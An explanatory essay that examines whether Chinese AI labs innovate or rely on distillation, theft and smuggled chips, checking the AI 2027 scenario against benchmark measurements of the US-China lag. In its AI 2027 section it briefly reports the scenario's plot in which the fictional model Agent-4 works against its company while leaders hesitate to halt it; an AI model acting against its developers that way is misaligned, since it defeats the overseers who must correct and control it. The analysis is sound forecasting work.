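# Do Chinese AI labs innovate at the frontier or depend on stolen technology? An assumption in AI forecasts

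## Who are the Chinese labs, and by what routes does know-how reach them?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and plans by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built most of the models at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. Chinese models reach the same levels later, and this delay is called the lag. Anyone who forecasts advanced AI has to assume something about how China keeps up. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China trails the United States and tries to catch up by stealing American models and methods. Critics reply that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have shown more ability of their own than the scenario reflects. Judging between these views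 requires knowing who the developers are and what, besides theft, could explain their progress.

### The developers

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese lab best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits funded the lab for three years before it took outside money, according to AI Central's *The Dark Horse Goes Public*. In January 2025 its R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock-market history. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found little if any direct state support behind the lab's early success.

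Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen family of language models, which come in many sizes. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded language-model family on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing such models.

Four other companies compete with these two. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and counts Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. MiniMax gets much of its revenue from consumers and from customers abroad. In December 2026 it unveiled a flagship model called M4, which it plans to publish for download, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. StepFun, in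 Shanghai, supplies phone makers and says more than 42 million handsets carried its models by early 2026. At the end of November 2026 it was about to release its next flagship, Step 5, according to City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch*.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Seedance video generators and runs Doubao, one of the three most used AI apps in China in March 2026 according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). Xiaomi, which sells phones and electric cars, makes the MiMo models. Other companies from outside the field have entered too. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, likened the situation in October 2026 to Apple, Epic Games and DoorDash all deciding to train language models from scratch. The leading Chinese model changes often, and Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations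 that release powerful models openly. A forecast that treats China as one lab with one strategy therefore leaves out a good deal.

### Weights, training and export controls

A trained model consists of its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run and modify the model without the maker's help.

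Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, software runs the model through a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion of these words and parts of words. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples. They also have it attempt problems, which a program or a person scores, and adjust the weights to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. Much of a model's skill at reasoning in steps, writing software and using tools comes from post-training.

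The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, use and modify. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Most leading American models are closed, while most of the Chinese companies above publish weights. Their licences differ. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, whereas Moonshot asks companies to credit Kimi K2 if they earn more than $20 million a month from a product built on it or have more than 100 million monthly users. Few developers release their training data and code, so a rival that downloads a model does not learn everything about how it was made. Luong notes that AI firms have strong reasons to guard their training know-how, the design of their computing infrastructure and the make-up of their data as trade secrets.

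Export controls instead target compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment for making such chips. By autumn 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example, without taking delivery of them.

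According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 treats such remote access much like a physical shipment. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. None of these chip rules prevents engineers in China from reading papers or downloading models.

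### Six routes to capability

A lab can gain capability in at least six ways, and they differ sharply in legal standing.

| Route | What the lab gains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research | New methods | Ordinary practice |
| Published papers and open weights | Methods and finished models that others give away | Ordinary practice, within the licence |
| Hiring | The skill and experience of people | Ordinary practice, unless a recruit brings a former employer's secrets |
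| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Selected skills of a stronger model | Ordinary practice in itself; a breach of contract where the model owner's terms forbid it |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute | A crime |
| Weight theft (copying weights from the owner's servers without permission) | A complete finished model | A crime |

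The evidence that Chinese labs do original research is largely public, because they publish technical reports that outsiders can check. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave a committee of the US House of Representatives several examples in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. DeepSeek devised a form of "sparse attention", which reduces the computation and memory a model uses to relate the parts of a long text to one another. Moonshot built an architecture that handles texts of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at much lower cost. Chan attributes this emphasis on efficiency largely to the labs having fewer chips and less money than their American rivals.

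Once a lab publishes a method, other labs can use it. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. In the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many Chinese labs built on Meta's Llama and its architecture, so American openness helped them get started. Chinese models have since become a common base themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63% of all new derivative models on Hugging Face were derived from Chinese models. Such borrowing is easy to misread. The table of Chinese labs in Luong's paper describes R1 as built on Qwen and Llama, but the Stanford brief shows that this is true only of a set of smaller models, which DeepSeek built from Qwen and Llama and trained to imitate the full R1. The full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is a separate model.

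Know-how from American and Chinese companies also spreads through the Chinese industry when people change jobs, though this route leaves fewer traces. Jiang Daxin, a former vice-president of Microsoft, founded StepFun in April 2023, and engineers from Microsoft and the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii joined him, according to Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026). DeepSeek has lost important staff to ByteDance, Xiaomi and Tencent. More and more of these people were educated in China, and Meinhardt and colleagues call this talent pool the bedrock of the country's open-weight development.

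The contested route is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a stronger "teacher" model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article that NDTV ran as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. One document, from November 2024, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the results of one expensive query.

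OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit it without permission. A lab that ignores such terms, or hides its identity to get round them, engages in unauthorised distillation. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, so the two governments do not agree on when a contract dispute becomes theft.

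The two crimes in the table would help a thief in different ways. A stolen method can improve every model the lab trains afterwards, but the lab still needs engineers who can make it work and compute to train a model with it. The lab can use stolen weights immediately, on whatever chips it has. But the weights are a single model from a particular date, so they start to become outdated right away, and they don't come with instructions for building the next model. A lab without strong researchers would have to steal again each time the frontier moved.

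### Smuggled chips are a separate matter

Chip smuggling gives a lab hardware, not know-how, though it is often discussed alongside theft. More chips let a lab run more experiments and train larger models, but the lab still has to know which experiments to run. A lab may train a model on smuggled chips using only its own methods, or buy its chips legally and rely heavily on distillation.

Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The same article reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. DePue made the claim in a post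 on X, and it remains his finding alone. If he is right, the labs had better hardware than outsiders assumed, which would make their methods look less efficient but would not show where those methods came from.

### Why "innovate or steal" is a false choice

Z.ai's GLM models show that one product line can draw on several routes. For GLM-4.5, the company trained separate expert models for reasoning, coding and tool use, then merged them through distillation, which broke no other company's terms because the models were its own. It took sparse attention from DeepSeek's published work. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which relays a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has linked Z.ai to suspected attempts to extract training data from its Claude models, and that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic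 have become better at blocking distillation. It adds that the Chinese companies accused of extraction either denied it or did not comment. Even if every accusation is true, the GLM models combine original engineering, borrowed public work and unauthorised distillation, so neither "innovated" nor "stolen" describes them on its own.

People disagree about how much each factor contributes, and most of them have a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan wants Washington to stop the distillation campaigns, but he testified that they "do not fully explain" the progress. He said the likely cause was a combination of more efficient models, smuggled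 chips, rented overseas compute and distillation, and he did not rank them.

A forecast depends partly on who could close each route and what Chinese labs would lose as a result. American labs can partly close distillation by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. They cannot recall the answers that Chinese teams have already stored, and a lab that one company blocks can turn to another. According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distill. (Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation improved its Kimi K3 and credited changes to its own architecture.) Better security at American labs would stop weight theft but not the use of published papers. Chan notes that American companies now share less of their best research, but Chinese labs can still learn from one another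 as long as Beijing and their own shareholders tolerate openness. Washington has no obvious way to stop Chinese labs from doing their own research or hiring engineers trained at Chinese universities.

Closing off hardware would mainly slow the labs down. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that tighter chip rules and blocked distillation could together increase the lag to as much as nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated for open-weight models in September. This rough guess combines two causes, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate the effect of ending distillation alone. It does imply that Chinese labs would still be less than a year behind if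 both routes were much more restricted.

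## What does AI 2027 assume about China, and how much of its story rests on theft?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues 2025) is a story, with dates and numbers, about roughly what its authors considered most likely to happen. They, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it after some 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. To avoid singling out real companies, they invented a leading American lab, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent. They were more confident about the period up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends, than about 2027, when AI systems in the story begin to transform AI research. In the story, China steals model weights in February 2027, so the theft falls in the less certain part.

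### Six months behind, for lack of chips

In *AI 2027*'s version of mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. Export controls and a lack of government support have kept it short of chips, and the chips it has are older and harder to work with. According to a footnote, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, Huawei's chips account for 800,000, smuggled Nvidia chips for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000, so smuggling provides 30% of the growth. DeepCent does "very impressive work" with what it can get, but it trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months.

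The evidence for the six-month gap is thin, consisting of one pair of models and a guess about unreleased work. AI 2027 compares DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's o1, a competitive model that it dates to the month before. It argues that the true gap was wider than a month because OpenAI had presumably had a model about as good as R1 for some time before releasing o1. A six-month gap is also not especially large in the story, which puts the other AI companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

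China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, now commits the state to AI and begins to nationalise research. At first the companies only share ideas. By the end of the year they share model weights and split work between their data centres. Almost half of China's AI compute already serves a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. This pooling involves no theft. Chinese spies do take algorithmic secrets from American labs, but AI 2027 describes this as constant and low-level, and does not quantify what DeepCent gains from it.

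A second disadvantage, besides chips, pushes Beijing towards a bigger operation. AI 2027 says that "China is falling behind on AI algorithms due to their weaker models." OpenBrain's methods improve faster because its researchers have better AI to help them, and its next model then helps them even more. AI 2027 does not claim that Chinese researchers have worse ideas.

### Why weights matter more than ideas in the story

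AI 2027 measures this help with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithmic research runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes the progress in one week that would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so an AI that writes code instantly isn't enough to make it huge. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic research goes only four times faster.

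The multiplier has two limits as a way to compare countries. It covers only algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The multiplier also compares a lab with the same lab without AI, so two labs with equal multipliers can advance at different speeds if one has more chips or better researchers.

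| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | China |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | 1.5, with Agent-1 | About six months behind |
| January–February 2027 | 3, with Agent-2 | Steals Agent-2's weights |
| March 2027 | 4, with Agent-3 | Is putting Agent-2 to work |
| June 2027 | 10, with Agent-3 | Still receives secrets from one spy |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
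| September 2027 | 50, with Agent-4 | Two months behind |

On these assumptions, stealing a method helps DeepCent once, and OpenBrain soon finds the next one. Stealing a model lets DeepCent find its own methods faster. If DeepCent had no AI help in January 2027 but otherwise worked as fast as OpenBrain, OpenBrain would make three months of ordinary progress each month and DeepCent would make one, so the gap between them would grow by two months of ordinary progress every month. If DeepCent could use Agent-2 as effectively as OpenBrain does, the gap would stop growing.

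The gain from stolen weights is smaller in the story, because DeepCent has models of its own. If those models are six months behind, they should give it a multiplier between 1.5 and 2. But the value of stolen weights still rises with each generation. AI 2027 estimates that Agent-1's weights would increase China's research speed by nearly 50%, and that Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's. Chinese leaders think they can probably steal weights only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. If they act early, they get a weaker model, and if they wait, they may no longer be able to steal one. They pass over Agent-1 and steal Agent-2.

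### From six months to two

The theft does not put DeepCent level with OpenBrain. DeepCent has about half as much compute, spread over a larger number of weaker chips of different makes, which are hard to connect efficiently. Its training code is also more complicated and fails more often. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, work that suits Agent-2 well, and that within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American labs. In the scenario, China already has a notable lab before it steals any weights. Russia, whose spies also routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, has no such lab and can make little use of the secrets.

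By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI systems give it a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. That is more than three times what Agent-2, the stolen model, gave OpenBrain in January. DeepCent has put Agent-2 through further post-training, and its last spy has sent home the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. AI 2027 therefore credits DeepCent with a good deal of development after the theft, some of it based on further stolen secrets. It puts DeepCent's pace at half of OpenBrain's, "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent now has nearly all of China's compute, which is 10% of the world's, while OpenBrain has 20% and American companies together have 70%.

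The theft shortens China's lag in calendar time, but on the story's own numbers China still falls further behind in research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a six-month lag in 2026 equals about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August 2027, so a two-month lag at that point equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

China's spying then ends. Under OpenBrain's new security measures, a similar attempt to steal its weights would take more than three months, and the US catches the last spy through wiretaps. The authors expect the gap to grow from here because DeepCent has to train its own models. They were less sure about the number of thefts than the finished story suggests. One of them later said in an online discussion that it had been a toss-up whether China also stole Agent-3 or Agent-4. They settled on a single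 theft partly because China was already so close behind that a second one would not have been worthwhile.

The short lag matters most to the plot in September, when OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to shelve the model until it understands what is going on. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is just two months behind, and opponents of a halt make the same argument to a government oversight committee in October. If DeepCent had been a year behind, OpenBrain could have stopped for several months and kept its lead. The theft also leads the United States to launch cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. DeepCent is a serious competitor before it steals any weights, but the theft creates much of the pressure that makes slowing down look too dangerous.

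### The authors' reply: "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought the scenario "underestimated Chinese ability to compete", as its authors put it. The AI Futures Project responded with a blog post, *Why America Wins*. *Why America Wins* praises China's talent and companies and calls DeepSeek impressive, but argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips, and it depends on equipment from America and its allies. AI 2027 estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. It forecasts that these shares will hold through 2027, even if China keeps smuggling chips as successfully as before. It also estimates that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending around a quarter as much on AI chips as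 American ones in 2025.

The 15% does not match the 12% in the scenario. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a technical supplement by one of the scenario's authors, gives about 12% in its summary and 13 to 14% in its detailed estimates, which include chips in Malaysia and Singapore that Chinese companies probably use. The discrepancy matters little, because the United States has at least five times as much as China on any of these figures. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the leading chips lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, though it leaves some chips out.

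*AI 2027* explains why China trails only briefly, despite America having five times as much compute, by assuming that China pools most of its share. No American company controls the national total. *AI 2027* estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. It assumes that China, with 15% of the world total, would put 10 percentage points into one national project, while the leading American company would grow to 15 or 20%. The leading American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. *AI 2027* calls these assumptions conservative because they have China centralising quickly and Washington enforcing its chip rules poorly. Apart from any theft, the close race therefore depends heavily on a political decision in Beijing to pool compute.

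The post also predicts that China will not be able to make enough of its own chips by 2027. Huawei could make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but only with wafers from TSMC, and its Chinese supplier, SMIC, had lower yields and worse performance. Without the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, the post expects China to need until the early 2030s to produce large numbers of homegrown chips, or until the late 2030s under strict sanctions. It acknowledges that if rapid AI-driven progress came only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, with a great advantage in energy as well as its own chips. The argument that America wins therefore depends on when that progress comes, and a reader who expects slower progress can accept the argument and still expect China to catch up.

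China's remaining potential advantage is talent. It has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, and good enough algorithms can make up for missing chips. The authors gave three reasons why this would not be enough. First, algorithmic secrets leak, so neither country can keep a large lead in methods. Second, if there is a gap, America is probably ahead, since Western models released around the same time as R1 offered better performance for their price. They also disputed the famously low figure for R1's cost. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding chips brings diminishing returns.

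The authors based this last claim on their model of how AI speeds up research. In that model, AI systems as productive as the best human researchers enlarge the talent pool 1,000 times but make progress only 25 times faster. On that scale, they wrote, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

AI 2027's own numbers suggest that a Chinese advantage in talent would matter somewhat. Suppose research speed rises with a fixed power of the amount of talent, which is a simpler assumption than the one AI 2027 makes. For 1,000 times the talent to make research 25 times faster, that power has to be about 0.47. Doubling the talent would then make research about 1.4 times faster, and quadrupling it about 1.9 times faster. By comparison, OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 is 1.5, which AI 2027 treats as a real edge over its competitors. The estimate for China is probably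 too high, because AI 2027 models the extra workers as equal to the best people in the field, and most additional graduates would not be. The authors also doubt that China has any net advantage in talent, given how many immigrants work in American labs. Still, a two- to fourfold advantage, if it existed, could offset a good part of a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times.

### The critics' case

Critics have attacked the account of China from several directions, and some of them think that the authors have it stealing too little.

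*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about a system that links 384 Huawei chips, objects that the compute forecast "basically completely ignores China" as a chip producer. It argues that such systems could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, leaving cost aside and assuming that everything works. The criticism is fair to the part of Dean's forecast that estimates world production from TSMC and the main makers of memory chips, but less fair to the forecast as a whole. Dean expects Chinese factories to produce large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's, and the scenario's figure for mid-2026 includes 2 million Huawei chips. The AI Futures Project also addressed the Huawei system, noting that it needs roughly twice the wafer and memory area to match Nvidia's performance. The disagreement is over cost, which the forum post sets aside and the AI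 Futures Project considers decisive.

Other critics doubt that compute matters as much as AI 2027 claims. If it did, they argue, DeepSeek would be obscure and everyone would use Meta's Llama 4. Dean estimated that Meta had around 13% of the world's AI compute in 2024 and devoted about 30% of that to advanced AI. That portion was roughly four times DeepSeek's share of the world total. The comparison counts against a simple reading of "it all comes down to compute". R1 does too, since DeepSeek had perhaps a fifth to a tenth of OpenAI's compute, yet it released R1 within months of o1. The forecasters reply that DeepSeek had bought many chips just before the export controls took effect, and that such successes would become harder to repeat. That prediction can be checked against later Chinese models.

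Critics also think Beijing has too little reason to act as it does in the story. Around mid-2026, OpenBrain's AI gives the company only a modest advantage in algorithmic research. The difference between a well-run lab and a badly run one can be larger, so it is unclear why Chinese officials would notice this advantage, let alone nationalise an industry over it. The story also includes little about why Chinese companies publish their weights. Publishing can reduce American companies' expected profits and win China goodwill abroad, and a government that valued those effects might not want to merge its labs into one secret project. In the same discussion, a defender of the scenario accepted that China might keep publishing as long as it remained behind.

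The critics who expect more theft point to distillation, which plays no visible part in AI 2027's account of China. By training on the answers of a rival's model, a lab may acquire much of the value of the rival's post-training without breaking into its servers. The plot partly addresses this objection, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot query. But OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, and a lab could then learn a good deal from it. As American companies sell more access to their best models, Chinese labs have less need to steal the weights to benefit from them.

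### Scarce chips and leaking ideas

*Why America Wins* states as its premise that China lacks chips, and never claims that China cannot invent. To that extent, the charge that it belittles Chinese ability is mistaken. In the scenario, DeepCent is only six months behind with a fraction of the leading country's compute, which would be impossible for a lab that merely copied.

But AI 2027 also assumes that leaks keep the two countries' methods similar, so compute determines who leads. Without leaks, differences in methods could accumulate for years, and whichever side invented faster would pull away. AI 2027 makes this point mainly to counter the suggestion that China's talent could carry it past the United States, but it applies equally to an American lead. In the scenario, China's access to American secrets helps keep DeepCent close behind.

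The AI Futures Project uses "stealing" broadly in its reply. It writes that "everyone is constantly stealing everyone else's algorithmic advances", and that America steals China's as well. Its examples include reading published papers, hiring away a rival's researchers and talking to its model. All of these can be lawful, and a Chinese lab that learned only in these ways would fit the argument as well as one that relied on spies.

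According to *AI 2027*, even a determined crackdown would probably not end the leaks by 2027 or 2028, because researchers would quit if confined to a military base without phones. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI 2027* also predicts that "slipstream effects" will persist, meaning that labs near the front will benefit from the leader's work as people change jobs, talk at parties, publish results and spy. The post argues that gaps between labs should therefore stay small, whereas in *AI 2027* they widen once the leader's own models do most of its research. One of the scenario's authors replied that he had since come to see the race as "more neck-and-neck than I realized", although he still considered the original a reasonable guess. He was referring to AI labs in general, not China in particular.

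The reply also puts China further behind than the scenario does, at three to six months through 2028 compared with two months from August to October 2027. The difference is small relative to the forecast's overall uncertainty, since AI 2027 says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in its story. But OpenBrain's leaders cite the two-month lead when they hesitate to stop Agent-4, and a six-month lead would give them three times as long to investigate.

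## How far behind the US frontier are Chinese models?

The actual US lead is hard to measure precisely enough to distinguish a two-month gap, as in *AI 2027*, from a six-month one. In 2026 most broad measures put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones, but an index weighted towards everyday office and coding work put one of them less than two months behind. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and partly because they convert scores into months in different ways.

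### From test scores to months

The research institute Epoch AI keeps the most useful record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one number per model. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them, Epoch uses item response theory rather than a simple average. This method from educational testing makes it possible to compare students who answered different questions.

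The pseudonymous Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains what the index estimates. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, s, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

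Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the real scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to a later Epoch AI dataset, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to slightly less than a month of progress.

Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score to date and finding how long ago the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. On this measure, American developers built every frontier model between January 2023 and December 2025, when the data end, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which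 OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The lag grows by a day for every day that passes without a better Chinese model, then drops suddenly when one appears. Epoch averages the lag over days, whereas news coverage tends to compare the two countries on the day of a big Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. A release-day lag of five months is therefore compatible with an average of seven, and does not by itself show that China is catching up.

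### DeepSeek-R1: five weeks or four months

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Epoch first scored it at 139.3, then at 139.7 after adding more results. No American model had exactly that score, but in the later dataset it falls between OpenAI's o1-preview (135.8), from 12 September 2024, and the full o1 (142.7), which the dataset dates to 17 December.

The American frontier passed R1's level with o1, which was released five weeks before R1. The most recent American advance that R1 had matched was o1-preview, released more than four months before R1. If American capability had risen in a straight line between those two releases, it would have reached R1's level in early November, about two and a half months before R1. Epoch's description of its method implies a lag of five weeks, but the shortest lag it reports is four months, so its published range is probably based on something closer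 to the comparison with o1-preview.

Another measure of the gap is how long Chinese models took to match o1. On the ECI, the original R1 scored three points below o1, and the 90% uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not quite overlap. DeepSeek's updated R1 came within a point of o1 on 28 May 2025, five months after o1's release, and a Qwen model from Alibaba passed o1 on 25 July, after seven months. The one-month gap in *AI 2027* is therefore only the time between two releases.

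Revised scores can also change the estimated lag. In Epoch's earlier data, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 had a score that the American frontier had passed seven and a half months earlier, in April. The later dataset gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released that day, nearly two points more. With the same method and one-point tolerance, the lag on that date falls to under six months.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in 2026

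Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the strongest Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to early August 2026, with a score of 157.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks before K3, has the highest score in that data, 162.5. Moonshot announced K3 and made it available on 16 July. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, the date SemiAnalysis gives for the release.

K3's score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it appeared. scaling01 reached the same range in July from a lower, preliminary score. The day before K3's release, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was 7.1 to 7.9 months behind by the same calculation, so K3 cut the lag by more than two and a half months.

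The gap looks steadier when measured by how long a Chinese model took to match each American record. The intervals below come from Epoch's later dataset and use unadjusted scores, with no one-point tolerance.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
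| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

The interval has shortened since the o3 generation, but the evidence for a lasting change is weak. The table leaves out records that no Chinese model has matched, and those may take the longest to match. One of them, GPT-5.4 Pro's, was already five months old in early August. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7, so the newest American record it had matched could be anything from Gemini 3 Pro's, which was eight months old, to GPT-5.4 Pro's, which was a little over four months old.

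Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed on 2 August with a score of 156.4, slightly below K3. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6, so at least four American models were more than three points ahead of the best Chinese one.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points, up from three months and about seven points in an earlier estimate. The frontier was moving unusually fast. It rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, and at that speed eight points take between four and five months. This explains why the lag was only four months, even though eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more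 than eight months apart. As in *AI 2027*, a month of lag represents a larger difference in capability when the frontier moves faster.

### What other evaluators found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted each field equally. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

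CAISI also uses a simpler version of item response theory, without slopes. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve like the one above. CAISI rescales the results so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

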